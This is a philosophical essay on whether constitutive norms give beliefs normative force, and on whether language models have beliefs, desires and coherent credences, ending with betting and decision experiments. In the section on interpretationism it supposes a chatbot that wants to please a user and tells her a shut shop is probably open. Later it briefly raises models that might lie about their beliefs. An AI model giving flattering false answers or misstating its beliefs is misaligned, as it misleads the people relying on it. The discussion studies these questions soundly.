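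Paakkunainen agrees with Enoch that the demand matters more than who makes it. She also doubts that only an agent could make it. A being that never acted might still be good at theoretical reasoning, understand what a reason for action is, and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. This seems possible, and it shows that little follows from closure. Ferrero has shown that we are acting whenever we ask whether to be agents, but he has not shown that (C) is true of agency.

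### Doing without a reason to be an agent

According to Paakkunainen, constitutivists should reject the demand for a further reason to be agents or to obey the standards of agency, instead of trying to show that nobody can make that demand. A red ball is red because of how its surface reflects light, and this explanation doesn't require the reflecting itself, or anything else, to be red. Similarly, the standards of agency might explain why some facts are reasons for us to act, even if we have no further reason to be agents or to obey those standards.

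She adds that a reason to be an agent wouldn't help constitutivists anyway. If that reason didn't come from agency, they would have to give up the claim that all reasons do. If it did, they would have to explain how, as they already must for every other reason.

This is a good reply to the demand for a reason to be an agent, but (C) still needs support. Suppose that going to the shop would be an excellent exercise of agency for the neighbour. Constitutivists must explain why this gives her a reason to go, since a move can be excellent chess even if no one has a reason to make it. Paakkunainen agrees that they need to explain this, and says that they already needed to before Enoch raised his objection. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) likewise argues that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, because both sides have mistaken the source of agency's authority.

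An example in Flowerree's *Epistemic Schmagency?* shows that we can have a reason to follow an activity's rules without having a reason to engage in it. Someone who finds herself driving, and can't think why, still ought to obey the rules of the road. But her reason is presumably that she might hurt somebody. That reason doesn't come from the nature of driving, so the example doesn't show that an activity's own standards can provide reasons.

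### Whether to believe well

Flowerree also raises Enoch's objection about belief. A sharp knife is better as a knife than a blunt one, but someone using a knife to tap out a rhythm has no reason to sharpen it. Perhaps a true belief is better than a false one only in this way, as an example of its kind. If so, calling a belief false does not by itself criticize the believer.

In one of Flowerree's cases, Alex reads that people with an unduly high opinion of themselves and their prospects tend to be happier and more successful. She decides to cultivate this bias, and asks why it should matter to her that such beliefs are bad as beliefs. Ferrero's argument from closure doesn't answer this question, because Alex is asking as an agent whether to hold some of her beliefs to the standard of truth, and she can ask this without already accepting that she should.

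Still, she couldn't exempt all her beliefs. She adopted the plan because she thinks the research is correct, and she needs accurate beliefs about what makes her more optimistic to carry it out. But these reasons to care about some truths depend on those truths being useful to her, so they don't give her a reason to care how many blades of grass are on a lawn.

Another of Flowerree's characters, Sam, is paranoid and thinks the postal service is spying on him. Paranoid thoughts can be more or less paranoid, and in that sense they have a standard of their own. Sam may be unable to stop having them, but it would be absurd to tell him that he therefore ought to have more paranoid ones. The case counts against the idea that an attitude's standards have authority just because someone can't avoid having the attitude, even if, as one might object, a very paranoid thought is only a typical example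 of its kind and not a correct one.

Flowerree concludes that norms of belief must get their authority from agency. The neighbour's walk is an attempt to buy milk partly because she thinks the shop is open, so we can't say what she is doing without mentioning what she believes. Flowerree compares beliefs to the paint in a painting, which is part of the painting and not merely a means of producing it. On this view, believing well is part of acting well. That would connect the neighbour's belief to her reasons for action, but only if the standards of acting have normative force, which Enoch disputes.

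Peter Railton discussed belief and action together in "On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action" (1997). Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, cites him for the view that aiming at truth is part of what makes a state a belief. Ferrero reads Railton as hinting that the constitutive features of belief may be too minimal to yield definite norms. For example, the standard of truth doesn't settle whether a lit window is enough evidence for the neighbour that the shop is open or whether she should also try the door.

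Ferrero, citing Railton, also distinguishes a standard that determines whether someone has succeeded from a guide that she follows in trying to succeed. People sometimes get to the truth more easily when they are not aiming at it. For example, someone who can't remember a colleague's name may do best to think about something else. So even if truth is the standard for all her beliefs and she has a reason to meet that standard, she may not have a reason to keep it in mind.

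Leffler raises a further problem using creatures he calls "shmelievers". They have only states that no norm of truth governs, such as entertaining a hypothesis or feeling that there are ghosts outside without believing it. Papineau's schmelievers, by contrast, have states that work exactly like beliefs. Leffler thinks that the norm of truth should apply to his shmelievers too and have force for them. He says it would be outrageous for someone in a political discussion to dismiss contrary evidence on the grounds that he was merely entertaining his claims. But if the norm comes from the nature of belief, it can't apply to creatures without beliefs.

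It is not clear that the norm should apply to them. The man in the discussion is at fault because he puts his claims forward for other people to accept. If he entertained the same claims privately while planning a novel, he could ignore the evidence without doing anything wrong. Leffler has a stronger argument against those who say that the norm has force because true beliefs are valuable. What is valuable varies from case to case, and sometimes another state would be at least as useful as a true belief. A defence of the norm based on usefulness therefore fails in Alex's case if her optimism does make her happier.

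### The telephone call

Hanson approaches the question by looking at how people can escape a norm. She starts with an example from Adam Leite. You are standing by a door at a convention centre, and everyone who has come out so far has had a dog, which is excellent evidence that the next person will have one too. If you aren't interested and form no belief about it, you haven't done anything wrong. But if you were curious whether the next person would have a dog, saw this evidence and still formed no belief, you would have gone wrong.

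Lack of interest excuses people only from norms that require them to believe something, such as "Believe what you have excellent evidence for". It doesn't excuse believing a contradiction, or believing something because one wishes it were true. In Hanson's terms, people can faultlessly "counterinstantiate" (do the opposite of what is required by) positive epistemic norms, but not negative ones, such as "Don't believe a contradiction".

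Hanson argues against explaining this asymmetry by saying that epistemic norms lack normative force. A guest who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner has broken a rule of etiquette, even if perhaps it doesn't matter that he has. The uninterested person at the convention centre hasn't broken any rule, and nobody would call her a bad thinker and list all the trivial truths she had ignored. Besides, if epistemic norms had no force, believing a contradiction would be just as faultless as ignoring those truths.

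We also can't deny that there are positive epistemic norms, because the curious person does go wrong. Some philosophers suggest that epistemic norms apply only to propositions someone is considering. Hanson thinks this gives the right verdicts, but asks why the norms should be limited in this way.

Hanson answers with an example from chess. Suppose you ought to move your queen to e5, but your telephone rings, you take the call, and you never get back to the game. You haven't done what you ought to have done, but you haven't played badly either. Hanson distinguishes three ways to respond to such a norm. You comply if you stay in the game and move the queen to e5. You transgress if you stay and make a different move. You sidestep the norm if you leave the game, since it applies only to people who are playing.

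Now suppose that you ought not to move your knight. You can escape this norm too by leaving the game, but then you won't be moving your knight, since putting the pieces back in their box isn't making a move. You can do what the norm forbids only by staying in the game and violating it. So you can faultlessly counterinstantiate positive norms of chess but not negative ones. Hanson found the same asymmetry in epistemic norms.

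Hanson concludes that epistemic norms are constitutive norms of the activity of considering whether something is so. The uninterested person sidesteps the norm about the next dog by not considering the matter. That person doesn't have to stop forming beliefs altogether, just as someone playing several games of chess at once can leave one and continue the others. But Hanson says that anyone who forms a contradictory belief about dogs is considering the matter, and so can't have sidestepped the norm.

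This last step seems doubtful. The father who is sure that his son has stopped gambling may never have considered the question. If the norm against wishful thinking applies only to people who are considering a question, he avoids it by leaving the bank statements unopened, yet he seems a clear case of someone who breaks it. Hanson could answer that the activity includes keeping a belief as well as forming one, so that the father would be subject to the norm for as long as he has the belief.

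A more serious difficulty is that a norm can apply only to people engaged in an activity without being constitutive of that activity. Drivers must stop at red lights and must not exceed the speed limit. Someone who takes the train is subject to neither rule. She can fail to stop at a red light without being at fault, because her train crosses the road on a bridge, but she can't break the speed limit for drivers without driving. Traffic rules therefore show the same asymmetry, even though people could drive without them. So the asymmetry supports the view that epistemic norms apply only to people who have taken up a question or formed a belief, but it doesn't show that nobody could consider a question unless those norms applied.

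### Leaving a norm's jurisdiction

Hanson's distinction between two ways of escaping a norm doesn't depend on that argument. A norm is jurisdictionally escapable if people can stop it from applying to them, as the chess player does by leaving the game. It is normatively escapable if it has no force of its own, so that people can transgress it without doing anything wrong in a sense that matters. Hanson tells the two kinds of escape apart by asking whether the person has done anything wrong by the norm's own standard. The guest in flip-flops has, so that escape is normative, whereas the chess player on the telephone hasn't, because the norm no longer applies.

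The two distinctions together give four classes of norm.

| | Has normative force of its own | Has no normative force of its own |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot leave its jurisdiction | Moral norms | Norms of etiquette and fashion |
| People can leave its jurisdiction | Epistemic norms | Norms of chess, sudoku and sports |

Hanson doesn't argue for all these placements. She argues that people can leave the jurisdiction of epistemic norms and of the norms of chess, and she agrees with Enoch that the norms of chess have no force of their own. She puts moral norms where she expects most philosophers would put them. She is inclined to place etiquette and fashion where the table does, but says she won't argue for it. She believes that epistemic norms have normative force, but argues only that they could have it while being constitutive.

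The table helps separate two objections that Enoch might be making. One is that people can leave the jurisdiction of any constitutive norm, but nobody can leave the jurisdiction of morality. Hanson thinks this is a good but not decisive objection to constitutivism about morality, and Ferrero's claim that nobody can leave agency is the right kind of reply to it. The objection doesn't work against constitutivism about epistemic norms, because people can leave the jurisdiction of those norms.

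But Enoch says that constitutivists need to give us a reason to be agents, which suggests that he is more concerned with normative force. Hanson replies that Enoch has shown only that the norms of chess lack force, and it doesn't follow that all constitutive norms do. Many philosophers accept that moral norms simply have force, with no further explanation. Someone could say the same about the norms of belief and still hold that they are constitutive.

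This reply is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped to explain normative force by (C). If the norms of belief have force as a matter of brute fact, their force doesn't come from being constitutive of something, and chess shows that being constitutive is not enough to give a norm force. Tom can therefore accept that his belief is subject to a constitutive standard and still ask what reason he has to meet it.

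### What an attributor can deny

If claim (2) is right, anyone who attributes a belief implies that it falls within the jurisdiction of a norm of truth, but this doesn't settle whether that norm has force. So one can say without contradiction, "John believes that he is healthy, he is mistaken, and he has no reason to care." Hanson might well disagree with the last part, but saying it doesn't show a misunderstanding of what belief is. Papineau could say it, and he and Hanson would still agree that John has a false belief.

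Someone who denies that a person has a reason to care about the truth may mean that the person has no reason to find it out. This is often correct. If the neighbour has plenty of milk and no interest in the shop, she has no reason to check whether it is open, and Hanson's view doesn't imply that she does. Denying that a person has any reason to avoid believing what her evidence rules out is more controversial. Suppose the neighbour has seen the shutters and is considering whether the shop is open. If epistemic norms give reasons by themselves, she has a reason not to believe that the shop is open, whatever she wants. Otherwise, she has such a reason only if something else depends on what she believes, such as whether she wastes an afternoon waiting outside. In either case, we can attribute the belief to her if she still thinks that the shop is open.

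Someone who attributes beliefs to a subject can't also deny that the subject's states respond to evidence at all, because there would be little left to call belief. But responding to evidence is different from having a reason to respond to it. We can say that a bee's map responds to evidence without supposing that the bee has a reason to care whether the map is accurate.

It is harder to take this detached view of one's own beliefs while making up one's mind. If Tom wonders whether to believe that the ball is red, he will look at the ball, even if he has just told Priya that he doesn't care about the rules of believing. Once he has looked, Priya can attribute a belief to him without first deciding whether he had a reason to get it right.

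## What theories of belief and desire imply about language models

Priya can attribute a belief to Tom without deciding whether he had a reason to get it right, because nobody doubts that Tom has beliefs, but people do doubt that language models have them. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a vast collection of text, a stage called pre-training, and then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Suppose the neighbour asks a chatbot built on such a model whether the shop opens on Sundays. It replies that the shop is open until four and that she should go early because the milk sells out. Does the chatbot believe that the shop is open until four, and does it want her to get her milk?

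Whether language models have beliefs and desires depends on the theory of belief and desire, and partly on which of the three claims that theory includes. Claim (1) was that attributors must endorse norms of rationality, claim (2) that attitudes are subject to norms, and claim (3) that a subject must accept or follow norms to have attitudes. Any test for belief should also give sensible results for other subjects, so if chatbots fail a test for a reason that applies equally to infants, dogs or careless adults, that is usually a reason to doubt the test.

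### What a chatbot wants, according to interpretationism

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 statement of interpretationism, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that people pass a test of this kind and apples don't. Gravity already explains everything an apple does, without supposing that it wants to be on the ground and thinks that falling will get it there. Thermometers are a closer case, since they respond to their surroundings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that interpretationists such as Dennett exclude them by requiring that attributing attitudes to a system explain it better than treating it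 as a physical object or an artefact.

Attributing beliefs and desires is much more useful for predicting the neighbour's chatbot than for predicting a thermometer. Nobody can work out what the chatbot will write by inspecting the billions of numbers in its network. But if we suppose that it believes the shop shuts at four and wants to help her, we can predict that it will advise her against going at five.

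We can also use the criterion to decide between rival hypotheses about what a language model wants. The hypothesis that it only wants to predict the next token, which was its task in pre-training, predicts a chatbot's behavior poorly. If the hypothesis were true, the chatbot would often follow a question with a joke or another question, as people do on the internet, but it answers instead. One could revise the hypothesis to say that the chatbot wants to write whatever its network makes likely, but this would fit anything it might write and so predicts nothing.

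Other hypotheses are harder to tell apart. Suppose the neighbour writes at five o'clock that she is on her way and hopes the shop is still open. A chatbot that wants her to have accurate information will tell her the shop is shut, while one that wants to please her may say it is probably open. By Goldstein and Lederman's criterion, we should attribute whichever desire better predicts the chatbot's answers over many such cases, whatever its developers hoped for.

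This verdict doesn't rely on any of the three claims. The attributor assumes rationality but needn't approve of it, and the chatbot needn't accept a norm. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on this view very simple creatures can have attitudes, and that attitudes don't require consciousness. Infants, dogs and careless adults therefore qualify, because a prediction can be good enough without always being right. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* notes that nobody could reconstruct a model's beliefs from internally incoherent behaviour.

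Lederman and Mahowald give a further reason to take such attributions seriously, which is that models can introduce new names. They first defend the idea that a language model is like a library, which passes on what people have written and adds nothing of its own. Even a model's new sentences might get their meaning from the human text they came from. New names are harder to explain this way. Suppose the neighbour describes three kittens to the chatbot, and it calls the smallest one Pickle and recommends taking Pickle to a vet. No earlier text used that name for that kitten. If the chatbot has beliefs and intentions, we can explain how the name refers to the kitten as we would for a person. An interpretationist can give this explanation, but someone who thinks that models have no attitudes needs another.

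We also have to decide which system the criterion applies to. The same model can defend astrology in one conversation and ridicule it in another, so no single set of beliefs will predict both. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to it, terms that leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires. If he is right, the two conversations about astrology are no more incoherent than a disagreement between two people, though a contradiction within one conversation would still count as incoherence.

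### A party in Smallville

Dispositionalists judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by what it is disposed to do, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some programs already have the right dispositions. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 using one of the models behind early ChatGPT.

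Each agent in Smallville begins with a short written description of its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around, the program adds written observations to a file called the agent's memory stream. The program uses the language model to rate how important each memory is, pick out those that matter now, draw general conclusions from them, and then plan the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting the residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

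By Stalnaker's definition, the agent wanted the party to happen, because it acted in ways that would tend to bring the party about if the contents of its memory were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's beliefs with sentences in its memory stream, and its desires with those that begin "You desire that". Such a sentence is a desire only because of what the program does with it, so typing one into a file is not enough to create a desire. If a programmer removed the step that passes goals to the planning routine, the agent would no longer want anything, even though the sentence would still be in the file.

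Such theories count many things as having beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on Stalnaker's account even a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goal. Infants and animals easily qualify, and an adult who forgets to buy milk still has the disposition to buy it. None of this requires claims (1) to (3), because the theory is only about what the agent does and would do.

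An ordinary chatbot is a less clear case than the party planner, since it may have no goal that lasts beyond a conversation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about representation, and in the version published in 2026 they still describe the evidence as "not decisive".

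### Experience and welfare

On Eric Schwitzgebel's theory, unlike those discussed so far, it matters whether the chatbot feels anything. He holds that a belief consists of three kinds of dispositions. Someone who believes that the shop is open is disposed to behave in certain ways, such as walking there, to think certain things, such as that she can get milk today, and to have certain experiences, such as surprise when she finds the shutters down. What she is made of doesn't matter in itself. A being with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case of a believer, and so a chatbot that behaved and reasoned in the right ways but felt nothing would be one too.

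Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel has never argued that his theory explains more than a version that leaves out dispositions to have experiences. They imagine an advanced alien species making contact with us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether their brains could produce experience. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing beliefs or desires.

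The example of the aliens supports separating belief from experience, but Schwitzgebel can accept much of the example. We would certainly call the aliens believers if that helped us deal with them. If we then learned that they felt nothing, we might qualify what we had said, perhaps by calling them borderline cases. His test doesn't exclude infants or careless adults, who presumably feel surprise as much as anyone does. It does leave uncertain whether bees are believers, because we don't know whether they feel anything. The test doesn't rely on any of the three claims.

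The hedonic theory is stricter because it ties desire to pleasure. On this theory, if the chatbot can't feel pleasure, it doesn't want the neighbour to get her milk, however hard it seems to try. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone might have moral desires of the kind Kant admired, which move them to do their duty without taking pleasure in it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini care about desire mainly because of its connection with wellbeing, or what is good for someone for its own sake. On a desire-satisfaction theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes better when she gets what she wants. If the party planner in Smallville wants the party and it takes place, this theory implies that something good has happened to the planner. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that several leading theories of mind and wellbeing together have similar implications, even for agents without consciousness.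 They don't claim to have proved that any program has wellbeing, but they think the uncertainty is serious enough to change how we treat such systems.

The argument depends on using the same notion of desire throughout. On Stalnaker's account, desires are so easy to have that the simple program trained by reward may have some. If it does, a desire-satisfaction theory implies that frustrating those desires is bad for the program. Many people would rather conclude that wellbeing depends on richer desires, such as those that involve pleasure. So saying that the chatbot wants to help does not by itself commit someone to the claim that ignoring its advice would be bad for it.

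### States inside the model

Representationalists hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the role of a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Schwitzgebel's estimate that probably most philosophers of mind accept some form of this view. On this view, a system could behave exactly as a believer would and still have no beliefs, because it lacked such internal states.

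Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent a thing. It might be that the state carries information about the thing, that the thing causes the state, that the relations between states mirror the relations between things, or that the state has the function of indicating the thing. Goldstein and Levinstein consider theories of all four kinds and argue that language models meet the main conditions of each.

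A representation may be a desire or just a fantasy rather than a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a natural way to sort them. Researchers find a state that represents something and classify it as a belief, a desire or an intention if it meets the conditions for exactly one of these. The paper argues that the tools now used to look inside models don't support such classifications even in standard cases, because they take too little account of a model's surroundings. It recommends studying behaviour first.

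Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also start from behaviour, and they reach the strongest conclusion in this debate, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They use connections between mental states to infer from what it does what else must be true of it. For example, if the chatbot has told the neighbour when the shop shuts, it presumably knew when the shop shuts, and if it knew this, it believed it. They also warn that doing something badly is not evidence of not doing it at all. The warning is sound, since a beginner who makes illegal moves is still playing chess. But it helps only if there is already some reason to think that the chatbot is more like the beginner than like the window dresser.

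### What the states are for

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider it too quick to argue that language models have beliefs because they have knowledge. We can learn a word's meaning from a dictionary, and tracks in the snow can show us which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Hofweber and colleagues are willing to grant that a model has internal states that represent the world, but those states may not be beliefs. A belief must have truth as its standard of correctness, unlike something merely imagined.

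They conclude that a model with only pre-training generally has no beliefs. Its task is to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text, and its internal states are good or bad according to how much they contribute to that task. The model might construct an elaborate picture of the world to predict text, and accuracy would be useful for this, but it would not be the standard for the model's states. If a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the false picture would be doing what it was supposed to do.

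Further training can change what a model's internal states are for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce answers that would get higher ratings. If the people reward truthfulness, among other things, then truth can become part of the standard for those states. Hofweber and colleagues mention two other ways this could happen. A camera might connect the model to its surroundings, as eyes connect us to ours, or developers might choose the training text because it is true. Text that just happened to be true wouldn't be enough, since the question is what the states are supposed to do.

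They acknowledge that raters reward what seems true to them, which isn't always what is true. They compare this with the old worry that perception connects us only with how things appear. A rater who checks a shop's opening hours before scoring an answer comes closer to rewarding truth than one who goes by how confident the answer sounds. So whether a chatbot has beliefs may depend on how carefully people rated its answers, which is surprising but not absurd if beliefs depend on functions.

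This is a version of claim (2). Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it. The beginner and the window dresser differ in a similar way. On this view, a pre-trained model is generally like the toaster, and a model trained to be truthful is like the person. The view doesn't require the model to accept any norm, so it doesn't include claim (3), and it requires nothing of the attributor. Infants' beliefs can get their standard from perception, which presumably has the function of showing how things are, and careless adults are still subject to the norms they break.

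Animals are a harder case for the view that a pre-trained model's states can't be beliefs because accuracy is only a means to predicting text. Natural selection favoured brains that helped animals to survive and breed, and a false picture of the world is sometimes more useful for this than a true one, as in Stich's example of the berries. Accuracy is therefore only a means to survival, so it seems that an animal's states can't be beliefs either. One can reply, following Papineau, that the function of an animal's beliefs is to help it act well by supplying accurate information. But one could equally say that the function of a pre-trained model's picture of the world is to help predict text by supplying accurate information. Further training would still make a difference, but perhaps only one of degree.

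### Coherence and degrees of belief

According to Hofweber and colleagues, anything that has beliefs is subject to norms of coherence. A model trained on internet text has learned from people who contradict one another, so it would be strange to require consistency of it if its only task were to match that text. People, however, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Once a model's beliefs are judged by whether they are true, consistency matters for the model too, because inconsistent beliefs can't all be true.

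There are also norms for credences, or degrees of belief, but a language model's probabilities are for tokens and not for propositions. Hofweber and colleagues define a credence by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and looking at the probabilities of its possible replies. Let as(*p*) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" or "yeah", and ds(*p*) the total probability of replies that dissent. The model's credence in *p* is then

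cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Suppose we ask the chatbot whether the shop is open, and its probability of assenting is 0.6, of dissenting 0.2, and of giving an evasive reply such as "I can't check opening hours" 0.2. The definition excludes evasive replies, so the chatbot's credence that the shop is open is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The definition also doesn't count replies such as "I am certain that it is" as assent, because we may want to check later whether the chatbot's claims to certainty match its credences.

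Now suppose that when we ask whether the shop is *not* open, the chatbot is equally likely to assent or dissent. Its credence that the shop is not open is then 0.5. Its credence that the shop is open is 0.75, so the two add up to 1.25 when they should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow this. If they had defined credence so that the two numbers always added up to 1, no model could violate the requirement, and it would not be a norm.

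To explain what is wrong with such credences, they use a theorem that James Joyce published in 1998. We can measure how far a set of credences is from the truth by the Brier score. For each proposition, we take the difference between the credence and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false, then square the differences and add them. A lower score is better. If the shop is open, the chatbot's score is

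(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.3125,

and if the shop is shut, it is 0.8125. With credences of 0.625 and 0.375, which do add up to 1, the scores would be about 0.28 and 0.78. These credences are closer to the truth whether or not the shop is open. Joyce proved that any incoherent credences have a coherent rival that does better in every possible case. If a model's beliefs have truth as their standard, its credences are therefore not as they should be.

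People's stated probabilities often violate the axioms too, as the woman who bought both rain tickets may have shown, so failing this norm doesn't set models apart from us. The speaker in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an imagined exchange with a sceptical audience, makes this point when someone doubts that a model's probabilities are real.

Explaining why a given model fails is harder. If its answers are inconsistent, it may have fallen short of the norm for its beliefs, or it may have faithfully learned inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues think today's models are subject to both standards, consistency and fidelity to the training text, and that separating their effects requires training a model on text whose consistency the experimenters control. The definition of credence also assumes that the model's answers reveal what it believes. If a model could lie, we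 would need another way to find out what it believes.

Their account is weakest on how beliefs change over time. They argue that norms for responding to new evidence don't yet apply to language models, because models don't perceive anything and it is unclear what their evidence would be. When developers edit a model to change one of its beliefs, the change merely happens to it, as when a blow to the head makes someone forget a name. That seems right about editing. But if the neighbour shows the chatbot a photograph of the shutters, and it replies that the shop must be shut after all, the photograph looks very much like evidence.

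Whether language models have evidence matters because some philosophers, including Flores, hold that a believer must be able to respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that believing something requires being able to revise the belief when the evidence goes against it. If Helton is right and models have no evidence, then they have no beliefs, and there is nothing for coherence norms to apply to. It is better to count what a chatbot reads or sees during a conversation as evidence, even though the chatbot may ignore it or give it too much weight, as careless adults also do.

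### If belief has a norm of any kind

Hernandez Flowerman reaches the opposite verdict from a similar starting point. She distinguishes three views of belief. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norms. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, accept a norm of belief only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativists accept a stronger norm. She argues that language models, given their structure, can't have beliefs or intentions if either the mere constitutivists or the normativists are right. If she is right, anyone who thinks that models have beliefs must deny that belief has any norm.

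Hofweber and colleagues accept a norm of truth and still attribute beliefs to some models. The disagreement is therefore about what a system must be like for the norm to apply to its states. If the system must accept the norm or be guided by it, the conclusion that models have no beliefs relies on claim (3), and bees and infants have no beliefs either. If its states need only have the function of being true, the conclusion relies on claim (2), and bees and infants may well have beliefs. But anyone who defends the conclusion must then explain why training a model to be truthful can't give its states that function. Careless adults have beliefs in either case, provided that the norm guides them some of the time.

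A purely conceptual norm is an especially weak basis for denying that something has beliefs. Suppose it is just part of the concept of belief that a false belief is incorrect. Then the norm applies to a chatbot's state exactly when that state is a belief, so we can't use the norm to determine whether it is one. A mere constitutivist who denies that models have beliefs must therefore rely on some further condition for belief, and we can ask whether infants and animals meet it.

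### Answering for what one says

The neighbour asks the chatbot why it says the shop is open until four, and it cites the shop's website. She points out that the website is three years old. The chatbot withdraws its claim and suggests phoning the shop. This is good play in Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons, because the chatbot gave grounds for its claim and took the claim back when it was no longer entitled to it.

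A system can respond to norms in this way without taking on commitments of its own. Someone who is committed to a claim is responsible for defending it or taking it back, and others may hold them to it. If Rosa says on Monday that the ball is red, Priya can still ask her to justify it on Tuesday, but a chatbot that keeps no record of Monday's conversation has nothing to defend. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund, the customer will expect the money from the shop, not the chatbot. The blog post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* reports a similar view, that current models lack beliefs and intentions but critics are wrong to dismiss the models' writing as meaningless.

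A careless adult can own a commitment and still respond badly to reasons. If someone insists that the shop is open and shrugs when Priya mentions the shutters, the claim is still his, which is why she can criticise him for keeping it. The chatbot does what someone with that commitment ought to do, but the commitment may not be its own.

The strongest form of claim (3) implies that belief requires owning commitments. If so, the careless adult has beliefs, but infants and dogs don't, and the chatbot probably doesn't either. If responding to evidence in the right way is enough for belief, infants and dogs have beliefs, and the chatbot may have some too. The second result is much easier to accept, and on that view owning commitments is a condition of something else, such as giving one's word.

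Haugeland would say that ownership requires caring about how things turn out. *Does anything matter to an LLM?*, the summary of a talk, sets a weaker condition. It asks whether language models are agents that can evaluate the world and their own actions as successes or failures, since a theory that explains meaning in natural terms needs at least that much normativity. An infant who reaches for a bottle, misses and reaches again seems to meet this condition. A chatbot that searches for a shop's opening hours, finds a shop with the same name in another town and searches again behaves as if it meets the condition too, though the failure may matter only to the person who wants to know the hours.

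## Tests of whether language models act on coherent beliefs

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a chatbot if doing so predicts its behaviour well enough, which depends on how well its answers and actions fit together. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure this fit. They ask a language model how likely something is, ask it to make a decision that depends on the answer, and check whether the decision fits the reported probability.

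### The treatment example

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and reports that the probability of a disease is 0.3. Treatment costs 40 whether or not the patient is ill, and it always works. Leaving the disease untreated costs 100. Waiting therefore costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, which is less than 40. A model that believes its own report and wants to keep average costs down will wait. It will treat only when the probability is above 0.4, the point at which both options cost 40 on average.

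If the model treats this patient anyway, it may be acting on a different belief from the one it reports, for example saying 0.3 but acting as if the probability were 0.5. Or its preferences may differ from the stated costs. If it counts an untreated disease as costing 150, waiting costs 45 on average and treatment is the better choice. Or the model may be incoherent, meaning that no settled combination of belief and preferences explains what it does.

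We can't tell from a single decision which of these is right, just as we couldn't work out the buyer's credences from two bets on the rain. Researchers need many decisions and an assumption about how beliefs lead to decisions. Some researchers tell the model how bad each outcome is and assume that it adopts those values. Others leave the values open and look for patterns of decisions that no preferences could explain.

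### Telling the model what is at stake

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence in an event, either by asking for it or from the probabilities of its possible answers. Then they gave the model an imaginary sum of money, showed it the market's probability for the event, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely should bet on it if the market's probability is 50 per cent, and against it if the market's probability is 80 per cent. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time.

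The models could handle simple bets. When the market gave the wrong odds on a fair coin, all but one of them always chose the right side. They also mostly chose the same side of the Metaculus bets when Pal and colleagues changed how much extra money was supposed to matter to them. This suggests that they were acting on something stable that differed from the confidence they had reported. But a model that always backs the likelier outcome, whatever the price, would show the same stability. Such a model would be acting on its belief but misunderstanding the bet. The coin test couldn't detect this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

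In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. In a third, a user told the models that their answer was wrong, and the experimenters recorded whether they changed it. Most models searched more and changed their answers more often when their confidence was low, but the connection was only moderate. It was not much stronger in well-calibrated models, those whose answers are right about 70 per cent of the time when they report 70 per cent confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models' stated confidence was useful for predicting whether they were right, but that they kept answering when the penalty for mistakes made it better to abstain.

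Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used simpler decisions and asked for the belief and the decision in the same response. In one case, a student has passed none of his courses, and the model must decide whether to offer him academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Let *c*₁ be the cost of acting when the event would not have happened, and *c*₂ the cost of failing to act when it does happen. Acting is better if the probability of the event is above

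*p*\* = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

For the student this is 100 / 1,100, or about 0.09. In the treatment example, *c*₁ is 40, and *c*₂ is 60 because treating an ill patient costs 40 instead of 100. The formula again gives 0.4.

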